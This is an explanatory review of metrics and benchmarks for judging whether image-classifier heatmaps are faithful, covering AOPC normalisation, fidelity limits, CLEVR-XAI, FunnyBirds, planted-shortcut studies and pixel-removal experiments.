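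The deletion score uses the same curve as AOPC but averages the output instead of its fall. In the example it is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4, or 0.4, and lower is better. If the steps are the same, the deletion score and AOPC add up to the starting output, here 0.9. For the insertion score, the evaluator starts from a blurred copy, restores the pixels in order of relevance and averages the output, which should recover early. The deletion and insertion scores both lie between 0 and 1 when the output is a probability.

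When the model is less confident, the deletion score improves but AOPC worsens. Suppose the outputs for a second picture are a third of those in the example, at 0.3, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.07. The output falls by the same proportion at each step, yet the deletion score improves from 0.4 to 0.13 and AOPC worsens from 0.5 to 0.17.

### Comparing the amount of relevance with the change in output

Like rank accuracy, the scores so far use only the order of the pixels. Correlation scores also use the amounts.

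The faithfulness estimate, which some papers call simply "faithfulness", is the correlation between the pixels' relevances and the falls in output when the evaluator alters one pixel at a time. It is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Altering every pixel separately takes a long time, so Tomsett and colleagues used the same 100 randomly chosen pixels in every picture.

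MuFidelity is the correlation between the total relevance of a group of altered pixels and the resulting fall in the model's output. By default, the software toolkit Xplique divides the picture into a 9 × 9 grid, sets a random 20% of the picture to a baseline value and repeats this with 200 different selections. If a heatmap has the same relevance everywhere, all groups of equal size have the same total, so MuFidelity is undefined because a correlation requires both quantities to vary.

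Infidelity treats the heatmap as a prediction of how much the output will change:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

The predicted change is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's relevance times the amount the evaluator changed it. Infidelity is 0 for a perfect heatmap and has no upper limit, because the prediction can be wrong by any amount.

Scaling up a heatmap can change its infidelity but not its correlation. Suppose a model multiplies four inputs by 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and adds the results. Each input is 1, and the evaluator sets them to 0 one at a time. A heatmap with these four values has a correlation of 1 and an infidelity of 0. Multiplying the heatmap by ten leaves the correlation at 1 but raises the infidelity to about 6.1. A heatmap of all zeros has an infidelity of only 0.075. Infidelity is therefore useful only for explanation methods whose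 values are meant to be in units of the model's output.

The DFKI catalogue also includes a check of whether the relevances add up to the difference between the model's output for the picture and its output for a baseline. Integrated Gradients satisfies this by construction, so passing the check is not evidence that its heatmaps are good.

The table gives the possible values when the model outputs a probability. With raw class scores, Fidelity+, Fidelity−, AOPC, deletion and insertion have no fixed limits.

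| Score | Possible values | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity+, change in probability | −1 to 1 | high |
| Fidelity−, change in probability | −1 to 1 | low |
| Fidelity+, share of changed classes | 0 to 1 | high |
| AOPC, most relevant first | −1 to 1 | high |
| AOPC, least relevant first | −1 to 1 | low |
| Deletion | 0 to 1 | low |
| Insertion | 0 to 1 | high |
| Faithfulness estimate and MuFidelity | −1 to 1 | high |
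| Infidelity | 0 or more, no upper limit | low |
| "Fidelity" in *DANCE* | 0 or more, no upper limit | low |

### The model's confidence limits the score

A probability cannot fall below 0, so Fidelity+ cannot exceed the model's starting probability. If a classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.6, even a perfect heatmap scores at most 0.6. The lowest possible score is −0.4, which occurs if the probability rises to 1. In general, for a starting probability p, Fidelity+ lies between p − 1 and p. AOPC cannot exceed p either.

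Teufel, Torresi and colleagues (2022) remark in *MEGAN* that a fidelity of 0.8 would be "quite high" for a classifier because 1 is the maximum. That is a reasonable rule of thumb for a very confident model, but a picture's score cannot exceed its starting probability. A fidelity of 0.8 is therefore a perfect score for a picture that starts at 0.8, and impossible for one that starts at 0.7.

The practical limit is often lower still, because softmax probabilities add up to 1 even for a blank picture. If a two-class model gives the predicted class 0.6 for the original picture and 0.5 for a blank one, removing every pixel yields a Fidelity+ of only 0.1. The score can exceed 0.1 only if the remaining pixels lead the model to favor the other class.

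Across a dataset, the average Fidelity+ cannot exceed the model's average confidence. Suppose two models both have an average Fidelity+ of 0.6, but one has an average confidence of 0.95 and the other 0.65. The heatmaps reach 63% of the maximum for the more confident model and 92% for the less confident one. Fidelity+ would be easier to interpret if papers reported the average confidence next to it.

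Average drop, a score common in work on Grad-CAM and related methods, measures how much the model's confidence falls, as a percentage of its original value, when the evaluator keeps only what the heatmap highlights. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 is a drop of 50%, and any rise counts as 0. Lower scores are better. A companion score, average increase, is the share of pictures for which confidence rises.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report neither, because the 2024 paper that introduced the explanation method Opti-CAM identified a flaw in both and proposed a corrected alternative. They use deletion and insertion instead. One weakness of average drop is that a heatmap highlighting the entire picture leaves the picture unchanged and so gets a perfect drop of 0%.

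### Two exactly correct explanations with different scores

Two models can be equally confident and still have different limits on their fidelity scores. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with two models that each multiply four inputs by fixed weights and add the results. When all inputs are 1, both models output 1.0 and each weight is the exact contribution of its input, so we know the correct explanation of each model.

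Model A has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. The evaluator removes its inputs one at a time, largest weight first, and the total fall in output after each removal is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The average of these four values is 0.75. Model B relies mostly on one input, so its output falls sooner.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |
| Total fall at each step, most relevant first | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 |
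| AOPC of the correct order | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Total fall at each step, least relevant first | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 |
| AOPC of the reversed order | 0.50 | 0.35 |

No other order scores higher than the correct one or lower than the reversed one, so scores can range from 0.50 to 0.75 for A and from 0.35 to 0.90 for B. The scores of 0.75 and 0.90 are each the highest possible for their model, although someone who saw only those two numbers would conclude that B's explanation was more faithful. They differ because the models rely on different numbers of inputs. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few inputs may be desirable, but they argue that it should be measured separately.

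Interactions between inputs also shift the range. Edin and colleagues describe a model that outputs 0.7 if at least one of two inputs is present, plus 0.3 if at least one of two other inputs is present. Its AOPC can range from 0.325 to 0.60. If the model instead requires both inputs in each pair, the range becomes 0.65 to 0.925. The worst possible explanation of the second model therefore gets a higher AOPC than the best possible explanation of the first.

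The faithfulness estimate avoids the problem for A and B, since the correct explanation has a correlation of 1 for both. It fails for the model that needs only one input of each pair, because removing any single input leaves the output unchanged and there is no variation to correlate with. Edin and colleagues also expect correlation scores to work poorly when inputs interact.

### Rescaling to the attainable range

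The solution of Edin and colleagues is to rescale each AOPC to the range that the model allows for that input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The formula printed in the paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give values from −1 to 0, but its algorithm subtracts the lower limit, as the formula here does. After normalisation, the correct explanations of A and B both score 1, and an AOPC of 0.70 becomes 0.80 for A but 0.64 for B. When the evaluator removes the least relevant inputs first, the best normalised value is 0.

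Normalising also removes the effect of the model's confidence, because the limits come from the model's own outputs. If all of those outputs were half as large, AOPC and both limits would halve, and the normalised score would stay the same.

An exact search for the limits tries every possible order of removal, which means 24 orders for four inputs and about 479 million for twelve. Edin and colleagues therefore also use beam search, which builds orders one input at a time and keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each stage, where B is the beam size. For N inputs, this takes on the order of B × N² runs of the model, compared with N for ordinary AOPC.

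Finding the limits for a text of 100 words or word pieces took about one minute on an A100 AI processor, with a beam size of 5 and BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. A text of 512 pieces took about ten minutes. Models trained on the news dataset AG-News needed a beam size of 1,000 before the limits stopped changing. Edin and colleagues suspect that these models rely on combinations of words that have an effect only together.

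For pictures, the number of model runs depends on the size of the pieces. The 9 × 9 squares of Samek and colleagues divide a picture into more than 600 pieces, so a beam size of 5 would mean about two million runs per picture. A grid of 81 cells would need only about 33,000, but the score would ignore any detail smaller than a cell. Beam search can also miss the true limits, and a heatmap that beats the best order found would get a normalised score above 1.

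### What rescaling changed for language models

Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models on five text datasets: reviews from Yelp, IMDB and SST2, news articles from AG-News, and SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. They removed words by replacing them with a neutral token and compared eight explanation methods. Their results show that attainable ranges can differ widely between trained networks, but not how much they differ between image classifiers, because all the data is text.

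On short Yelp reviews, where an exact search was possible, the average upper limit on AOPC was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the limit for the first model but poor for the second.

To see whether this affects conclusions, Edin and colleagues ranked the models and the explanation methods with and without normalisation. The table shows how well the rankings agree on longer texts, measured by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

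| Dataset | Models, most relevant first | Methods, most relevant first | Models, least relevant first | Methods, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalisation mostly preserved the order of the explanation methods but often changed the order of the models. The figures for SNLI and AG-News deserve less weight because only three models were trained on each. With three models, swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

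Normalisation can change the order of the methods only when scores are averaged over several inputs. For a single input, it applies the same increasing linear function to every score, so the order stays the same. Averaging the normalised scores gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range, which can reverse the order of two methods whose averages are close.

Plain AOPC is therefore usually adequate for choosing between explanation methods for one model, but it is a poor basis for claiming that one model is easier to explain than another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compared models this way, and they argue that the conclusions may need re-examining.

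Normalisation had a larger effect on short texts. Edin and colleagues suggest that removing most words from a long text makes no difference to a model's output, so different models' score limits are closer together. If this is right, differences between these limits could be a smaller problem for pictures with large irrelevant areas, at least when the evaluator removes every pixel.

Samek and colleagues report a related pattern in pictures, where the gap between the heatmaps and a random order was much smaller for scenes, such as rooms and landscapes, than for objects. They attribute this to evidence being spread over almost the entire scene, so even an ideal order could not do much better than a random one.

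### Comparing with a random mask of the same size

A cheaper reference point is the score of a random selection. Teufel and colleagues needed one because their models predict quantities such as the solubility of a molecule, which have no natural maximum. For each explanation, they draw ten random masks that select the same share of the input, and subtract their average:

relative fidelity = Fidelity+ of the explanation − average Fidelity+ of the random masks

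A relative fidelity of 0 means that the explanation is no better than chance. The score has no fixed upper limit when the model predicts a quantity. In one comparison on artificial graphs, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 1.10. The team's own method had the highest average, but its standard deviation over 25 runs was 3.03, so the result is not good evidence of an advantage.

For classifiers, random masks reveal how misleading the raw values can be. The survey of graph neural networks includes these results for selections of 30% of the input:

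| Dataset | Explanation method | Fidelity+ | Fidelity+ of a random selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs (artificial graphs) | GNNExplainer | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Graph-SST2 (sentences) | SubgraphX | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

The method with the higher score barely beats chance. On the artificial graphs, removing almost any 30% of the input greatly changes the output, perhaps partly because the damaged graphs no longer resemble the training data.

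Samek and colleagues used the same idea for AOPC and plotted each method relative to a random order of removal. For one set of scenes, gradient heatmaps did worse than the random order. The heatmaps' AOPC alone would not have shown this, because removing random parts of a picture also lowers the output. Tomsett and colleagues also scored a map of the picture's edges, the baseline that Kuturin and colleagues used for localisation scores.

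A random mask needs to match the explanation in shape as well as size, because scattered pixels and a solid patch may cover the same area but damage a picture in different ways. If the heatmap selects a patch, random patches make a fairer comparison than random pixels.

The random baseline remains useful after normalisation, because a normalised AOPC of 0.5 does not have the same meaning for every model. We can work out the average over all possible orders for the four small models of Edin and colleagues:

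| Model | Attainable range | AOPC of a random order | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| Needs one input of each pair | 0.325 to 0.60 | 0.417 | 0.33 |
| Needs both inputs of each pair | 0.65 to 0.925 | 0.833 | 0.67 |

A normalised score of 0.5 is exactly chance for A and B, better than chance for the model that needs one input of each pair, and worse than chance for the model that needs both. Chance levels may also differ between trained networks. On long Yelp reviews, the best explanation method had a normalised score of 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the method's assumptions fit the lower-scoring model badly, but part of the gap could come from different chance levels. Scoring random orders for both models would show whether their chance levels differ.

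## Experiments where the relevant pixels are known

For a model with four inputs, simple arithmetic gives the correct explanation. A trained image classifier is too large for that, so researchers control the images instead. They generate images in which the information needed for the answer lies in a known place, train a model until it answers almost perfectly, and check whether the heatmaps highlight that place. The weakness of this method is that it assumes a model that answers correctly must have used the information there.

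### The CLEVR-XAI benchmark

Rank accuracy and mass accuracy both come from CLEVR-XAI, which Arras and colleagues built with an existing generator of computer-rendered scenes. Each scene shows 3 to 10 objects on a grey surface. The objects come in eight colours, two materials, two sizes and three shapes. The model receives a picture and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and picks one of 28 answers. This test is stricter than ordinary classification because the correct heatmap for a picture changes with the question, so an explanation method that just outlines every object does badly.

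The benchmark has 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex questions. Each simple question is about one property of one object. The complex questions also involve comparing, counting or locating objects. The rendering software records which pixels belong to which object, so nobody has to draw the masks by hand.

Arras and colleagues trained a Relation Network, a model that compares pairs of image positions while taking the question into account, on a separate set of 70,000 images. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. They then scored ten explanation methods, using only the questions the model had answered correctly.

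Five of the ten are plain gradients, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and Deconvnet. Gradient×Input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad and VarGrad take the mean and the variance of the gradients over many noisy copies of the picture. Guided Backprop is a stricter version of Deconvnet, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop heatmap by the Grad-CAM heatmap. The table has an eleventh row for Excitation Backprop, which is LRP with one particular rule in every layer. The table shows average scores on the simple questions, with a mask that covers only the object the question is about. "Confident" means that the model gave its answer a probability above 0.99999, and "large" means that the object covers more than 1,000 of the 16,384 pixels.

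| Method | Mass, all | Mass, confident | Mass, large | Rank, all | Rank, confident | Rank, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
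| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

The best methods clearly find the right object. LRP places 85% of its relevance there, compared with a chance level of about 3%. When the mask covers every object in the scene, LRP's mass accuracy is 0.96, so about 11% of its relevance lies on other objects and only 4% on the background.

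Grad-CAM's average rank accuracy of 0.17 is misleading, because the median is 0.01. For half of the questions, almost none of the top-ranked pixels lie on the object. This is probably because the network's last feature maps have only 7 × 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to about 334 pixels of the picture, while the objects that the generator classes as small average 189 pixels. On the large objects, Grad-CAM's median rises to 0.58. Its poor result therefore reflects small objects and coarse grids more than Grad-CAM in general.

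Object size affects the other methods too. The mass accuracy of plain gradients rises from 0.49 to 0.82 on large objects, although the chance level there is still only 0.06 to 0.12. Higher model confidence has a smaller effect, but it lowers none of the averages in the table. The explanation methods are the same in all columns, so each score depends partly on the model and the question.

For complex questions, it is less clear which objects a mask should include. Arras and colleagues built masks from the generator's procedure for answering a question, which filters the objects step by step. Their narrowest mask contains only objects that the procedure must single out, such as a particular sphere when the question asks about things of the same size. A wider mask contains every object that any step selects. Switching from the narrow mask to the wide one raises LRP's mass accuracy from 0.82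 to 0.91 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.67 to 0.87. The heatmaps are the same, so up to 0.20 of the score depends on how the evaluators think a question should be answered.

### Tuning on the test

Arras and colleagues tried several settings of each method and reported the one that scored highest on the benchmark, without setting aside separate questions for the final score. With tens of thousands of questions and only a few settings per method, chance probably had little effect on the averages. But the averages show how well a method can do when its settings are tuned using masks of the relevant pixels, which a radiologist choosing settings for a scan doesn't have. SmoothGrad and VarGrad would each have scored at least 0.10 lower in mass accuracy with the settings that SmoothGrad's inventors recommend.

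The choice of baseline matters even more for Integrated Gradients. Both scores are 0.27 with the usual black baseline, but they rise to 0.71 and 0.53 when the baseline is the average colour of the training images, a grey.

The method's formula explains much of the difference. It multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the pixel's value minus the baseline's. The grey surface in these pictures is almost the same as a grey baseline, so the heatmap is nearly empty there whether or not the network uses the surface. With a black baseline, the whole surface can receive relevance. That heatmap explains why the output differs from the output for a black image, and the grey surface may well be part of the reason. The 0.27 could therefore come from a reasonable explanation of a different comparison. The formula also partly explains the method's mass accuracy of 0.97 for all objects together. Arras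 and colleagues similarly note that Gradient×Input would probably have scored higher if they had shifted the pixel values to put the background near zero.

### Does the model use the marked object?

The masks mark the pixels that show the answer, so the scores are evidence of faithfulness only if the network uses those pixels. Besides the uniform background, Arras and colleagues point to questions about colour, whose answer is visible only on the object itself. When they repeated the comparison with colour questions alone, the scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02. They conclude that the network focuses on the object being asked about, whatever the type of question.

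The argument is good but incomplete. It relies on heatmaps to establish which pixels the network uses, but the experiment is supposed to test whether heatmaps show this correctly. The masks also leave out shadows, which Arras and colleagues admit could help the network recognise a shape. And the network may need other objects to work out which one the question refers to, in which case some relevance outside the mask is correct.

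The assumption can fail when the network answers a question wrongly. In one example, the network was asked the colour of a yellow rubber ball in a scene that also contains a small brown cylinder, and it answered "brown". All eleven heatmaps have a mass accuracy of 0.0 because they highlight areas outside the ball, most visibly the cylinder. If the network based its answer on the cylinder, a heatmap that highlights the cylinder is faithful but still gets the lowest possible score.

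The reverse can also happen. When the question was about a small purple block, the network answered "blue", apparently because it used a large blue cube. Mass accuracy is 0.37 for LRP and 0.94 for plain gradients. If the network used the blue cube, the heatmap with the best score is among the least faithful. In a third mistake, the network called a small red ball brown. LRP places 88% of its relevance on the ball, so the network seems to have found the right object but misread its colour.

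These cases are why Arras and colleagues left wrong answers out of the averages. A network can also use the wrong object and give the right answer by luck. With only two materials, it would name the right one about half the time. Such lucky answers must be rare here, because errors make up less than 2% of the total. Even if every error on the simple questions came from using the wrong object, there would be about one lucky answer per error on questions about material, and about one per seven errors on questions about colour, which has eight possibilities. Lucky answers could ruin the score of an individual heatmap but would hardly change the averages.

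Arras and colleagues name uncertainty in the network as one reason why no method may reach 1.0. There must be other reasons, because LRP's mass accuracy is only 0.90 even when the network is almost completely sure of its answer.

### Features that the model cannot do without

A trained network can ignore features that its designers consider essential. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *AttributionLab* by training a network to distinguish two pictures, each with one object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy both on the full pictures and when shown only the edge objects. With only the central objects, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, so the network had learned nothing from them.

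Training on only two pictures did little to make this network learn more than one clue, whereas the network of Arras and colleagues trained on about 700,000 questions. The example shows that a model can reach perfect accuracy without using every marked feature, but not that this is common. A faithful heatmap would score lower on rank accuracy here, as it would for any model that uses only part of the mask, but it would not score lower on mass accuracy.

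Some recent benchmarks still depend on the assumption. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) pastes circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and considers it reasonable to assume that the regions the model uses to decide match the shapes. The shapes do contain the answer, but a network might recognise a square by its corners, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and a faithful heatmap would then leave most of the square blank.

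Comparing two models is one way to weaken the assumption. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted pictures of objects onto scenes and trained one model to name the object and another to name the scene. The object should receive more relevance in the first model than in the second. The comparison assumes only that the object matters more to the first model, but it doesn't show how much relevance would be correct.

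Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, forced a model to use a planted feature. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label. Then they altered every picture with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A model that ignores the alteration can only guess, so a model that is right more than 95% of the time on new pictures must be using the altered region.

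They also noticed that the mask has to include every place where a watermark could have been. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom. A model can recognise the second class because the top is empty, and a heatmap that highlights the empty top is then correct. According to Zhou and colleagues, some earlier benchmarks marked only the feature that was present and could reject correct heatmaps. They also retested a dataset of dogs and birds whose designers had expected models to use the background. A model trained on it was accurate with the background alone, but also with the animal alone.

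Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models, of which 70 passed the 95% mark. For these 70, mass accuracy (with absolute values) should be close to 1, but none of the five explanation methods achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by hiding many combinations of regions. Its mass accuracy averaged 0.69 when the altered region covered 40% of the picture. The chance level there is 0.40, so SHAP scored 1.7 times chance, or 0.48 after correction for chance.

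This is stronger evidence against the heatmaps than a low score on CLEVR-XAI, because the labels make it unlikely that the model used anything outside the region. Nothing there helps on new pictures, but a network can still react to irrelevant details that it memorised in training.

### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues removed the remaining doubt by setting the network's weights by hand. Their pictures show patches of several colours on a dark background, and the network must name the colour that covers the most pixels. It does this by detecting each colour and counting its pixels. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, comparable to a small trained network. By construction, every pixel in a coloured patch matters, and all pixels of one colour matter equally. The softmax at the end makes pixels of the other colours count against the answer, so the correct signs are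 also known.

In this test, precision is another name for mass accuracy, and recall measures how much of the mask the heatmap covers. A method passes if the harmonic mean of the two is at least 0.5. Requiring full coverage is fair here because this network uses every pixel in the mask.

Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey with red, green and blue values of 20 out of 255. It failed when the baseline was pure black, which people would barely be able to tell from that grey. This result comes from a network whose workings are fully known, and it supports the finding on CLEVR-XAI.

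DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, passed when the evaluators ignored signs but failed when they scored evidence for and against the answer separately. A user could trust it to find the pixels that matter, but not to show whether they count for or against the answer. Grad-CAM, which came last on CLEVR-XAI, passed as a detector of positive evidence. Zhang and colleagues used blurred masks for Grad-CAM to allow for its coarse grid, so this result is compatible with the one from CLEVR-XAI.

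Zhang and colleagues could be certain how their network worked because they built it by hand, but they acknowledge that such a network does not fully resemble a trained one. Trained networks rarely give equal weight to every pixel of an object, and how a method handles unequal weights is much of what a user wants to know.

### Birds with removable parts

Another solution is to measure what a trained network uses. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50,500 pictures of birds from 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To find out how much the beak matters to a network, they rendered the same bird without a beak and recorded how much the class score fell. The training data also includes birds with missing parts, so pictures like these are not new to the network.

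Here, the correct explanation depends on which parts of the image the network uses. If it recognises a species by its tail alone, a correct heatmap highlights only the tail, even though the designers gave every species five distinctive parts.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods and scaled every score to between 0 and 1. Their correctness score is based on the rank correlation between each part's importance in the heatmap and the fall in class score when that part is removed. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, so they halve it and add 0.5. A heatmap unrelated to the network therefore averages 0.5, and a correctness of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.2.

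Hesse and colleagues found that every method they examined was weak on correctness. The heatmaps often marked important areas but did not reliably show which mattered most. The ranking of the methods also changed with the type of network. Hesse and colleagues report an average of three kinds of score for each combination of method and network, but doubt that a single number is enough to compare methods.

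Their reference values also have a weakness, because they come from removing one part at a time. The designs allow 216 combinations of tail, wings and beak, so those three parts usually identify one of the 50 species without the eyes or feet. If a network has learned several such clues, removing any one part may change its output little, and the test would then rate parts as unimportant even though the network uses them. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the network handles each part separately.

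Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended the approach to black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, time series and tables of numbers. They scaled each heatmap and the reference to a total of 1, took the smaller of the two values at every pixel and added these up, so identical maps score 1. On the silhouettes, Integrated Gradients and the related method DeepLIFT shared the highest average score, 0.38.

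The average score was 0.38 and the standard deviation was 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.49 possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. Many heatmaps must therefore have scored near 0 and many others near 1, with few near the average. A different measure reversed the order of the methods. LIME divides the picture into segments and estimates the effect of each. It came last on the overlap score, with 0.29, but first on a score for separating relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, with 0.93. Integrated Gradients got 0.51 on that second score, where chance is 0.5. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME's segments separate the bird from the background well, but that LIME still assigns the wrong amounts of importance to the parts.

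Their experiment with tabular data shows how strongly the reference can favour one method. Plain gradients scored 0.98, against 0.64 for Integrated Gradients. To obtain the reference, the evaluators lowered one input by a hundredth of its range and recorded the change in output. This is almost exactly how one would estimate a gradient, so plain gradients were very likely to score well. The ranking might have been different if the evaluators had set the input to zero, as a removal test would. Even with full access to the model, the "true importance" of an input depends on how the evaluator chooses to change it.

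### Moving the heatmap without changing the model

A developer can train a model until its heatmap falls on the right part of a picture. This improves the localisation score, but the model may still rely on the same clues as before. An earlier study of brain tumours could not determine whether the clues had changed, because nobody knew what the classifier was using. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this with planted shortcuts.

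The evaluators pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and trained networks to name the garment. Each training set also contained one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the garment in 50, 80 or 95% of the pictures. At test time it was random, so a network that depended on it lost accuracy. They also showed the networks the garment alone and the shortcut alone to measure directly what each network could use.

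Two of the training techniques act on the heatmap. One penalises relevance outside the garment, and the other rewards a heatmap that matches the garment's outline. A third adds training pictures in which only the garment is visible. The table gives the largest average improvements for each approach, in percentage points.

| Training technique | Relevance on the garment | Accuracy with random shortcuts |
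|---|---|---|
| Acting on the heatmap | up to +14 | up to +1.6 |
| Adding garment-only pictures | modest gains | up to +4.8 |

Relevance on the garment is mass accuracy computed with absolute values. Training on the heatmap raised it substantially, but the networks performed only slightly better without the shortcut. The 1.6 points may overstate the improvement, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each technique by its accuracy on the same test pictures.

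The heatmaps also hint that the networks had changed less than it seemed. The training used gradient heatmaps, and relevance moved onto the garment most clearly in those and in closely related methods. It moved less, and less consistently, in LIME, SHAP and a method that covers one patch at a time. If the networks had switched to using the garment, we would expect all of these methods to show it.

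Garment-only pictures worked best against the corner patch and strongly matched backgrounds, where keeping only the garment removes the shortcut. They did little against the tint, which also covers the garment.

Fidelity scores did not reliably indicate whether the network was using the relevant pixels. When backgrounds matched the garment 95% of the time, garment-only training improved accuracy and made the network rely more on the garment, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. In another case, a combination of techniques made the network rely less on the corner patch and moved the heatmaps onto the garment, but fidelity also fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps had changed more than the network's actual reliance on those pixels.

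The attainable range is another possible explanation, since heatmaps may be able to reach a higher fidelity score for a network that relies on a small patch than for one that relies on a whole garment. The study's score does not correct for this, so a fall after training is weak evidence that the heatmaps got worse.

Developers are better off testing the model's behaviour directly. A 14-point rise in mass accuracy could not show whether the networks had stopped using the shortcut, but testing them on pictures with the shortcut removed or randomised showed this clearly.

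### What carries over to real images

Zhang and colleagues argue that a method which fails in a simple, controlled setting cannot be trusted in a complicated one. Their test is designed to disprove the claim that a method works for all networks by finding one where it fails, so passing the test doesn't show that the method will work on another network. This logic is sound, but most of the failures above have specific causes. Grad-CAM fails on objects smaller than its grid cells, and Integrated Gradients fails with an unsuitable baseline. A user whose tumours are much larger than a grid cell therefore has less reason to worry about Grad-CAM's result on CLEVR-XAI than one whose lesions are smaller than a cell.

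Success on artificial data is harder to transfer to natural images. Integrated Gradients did well when the evaluators knew the background colour, but an ordinary photograph has no such colour. Photographs also contain context that the classifier may be using, and evaluators can't look up where the needed information is, as they can with generated images. For this reason, Hesse and colleagues recommend using artificial data alongside tests on natural images.

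LRP's 0.85 comes from one 12-layer network, with rules chosen on the benchmark. The order of methods on the invented birds changed with the type of network, so a hospital with a different classifier cannot assume that LRP would come first.

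## Experiments that remove pixels or alter the model

A removal experiment needs only a trained classifier and some photographs, not the generated pictures or planted features that experiments with known answers require, so an evaluator can run it on the model people want explained. However, as Sundararajan and colleagues objected, the output may fall only because the altered picture looks strange.

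### A removal experiment step by step

Suppose a classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.90 for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. The evaluator ranks the 50,176 pixels by relevance, replaces the top 10% with the average colour of the training images, records the new probability, and repeats this until every pixel has been replaced. In a second run, the evaluator replaces the pixels in random order.

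If the first step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40 in the heatmap's order and to 0.55 in random order, only the extra fall of 0.15 counts in the heatmap's favour, and only if the two removals damaged the picture equally.

### Lost evidence or a damaged picture

A photograph full of grey specks is off-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training images. The model never learned that grey pixels stand for missing information, so it may treat them as evidence for something else.

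In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be, using ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The network classified 76.68% of the intact pictures correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of what a classifier needs, so the first network must have failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

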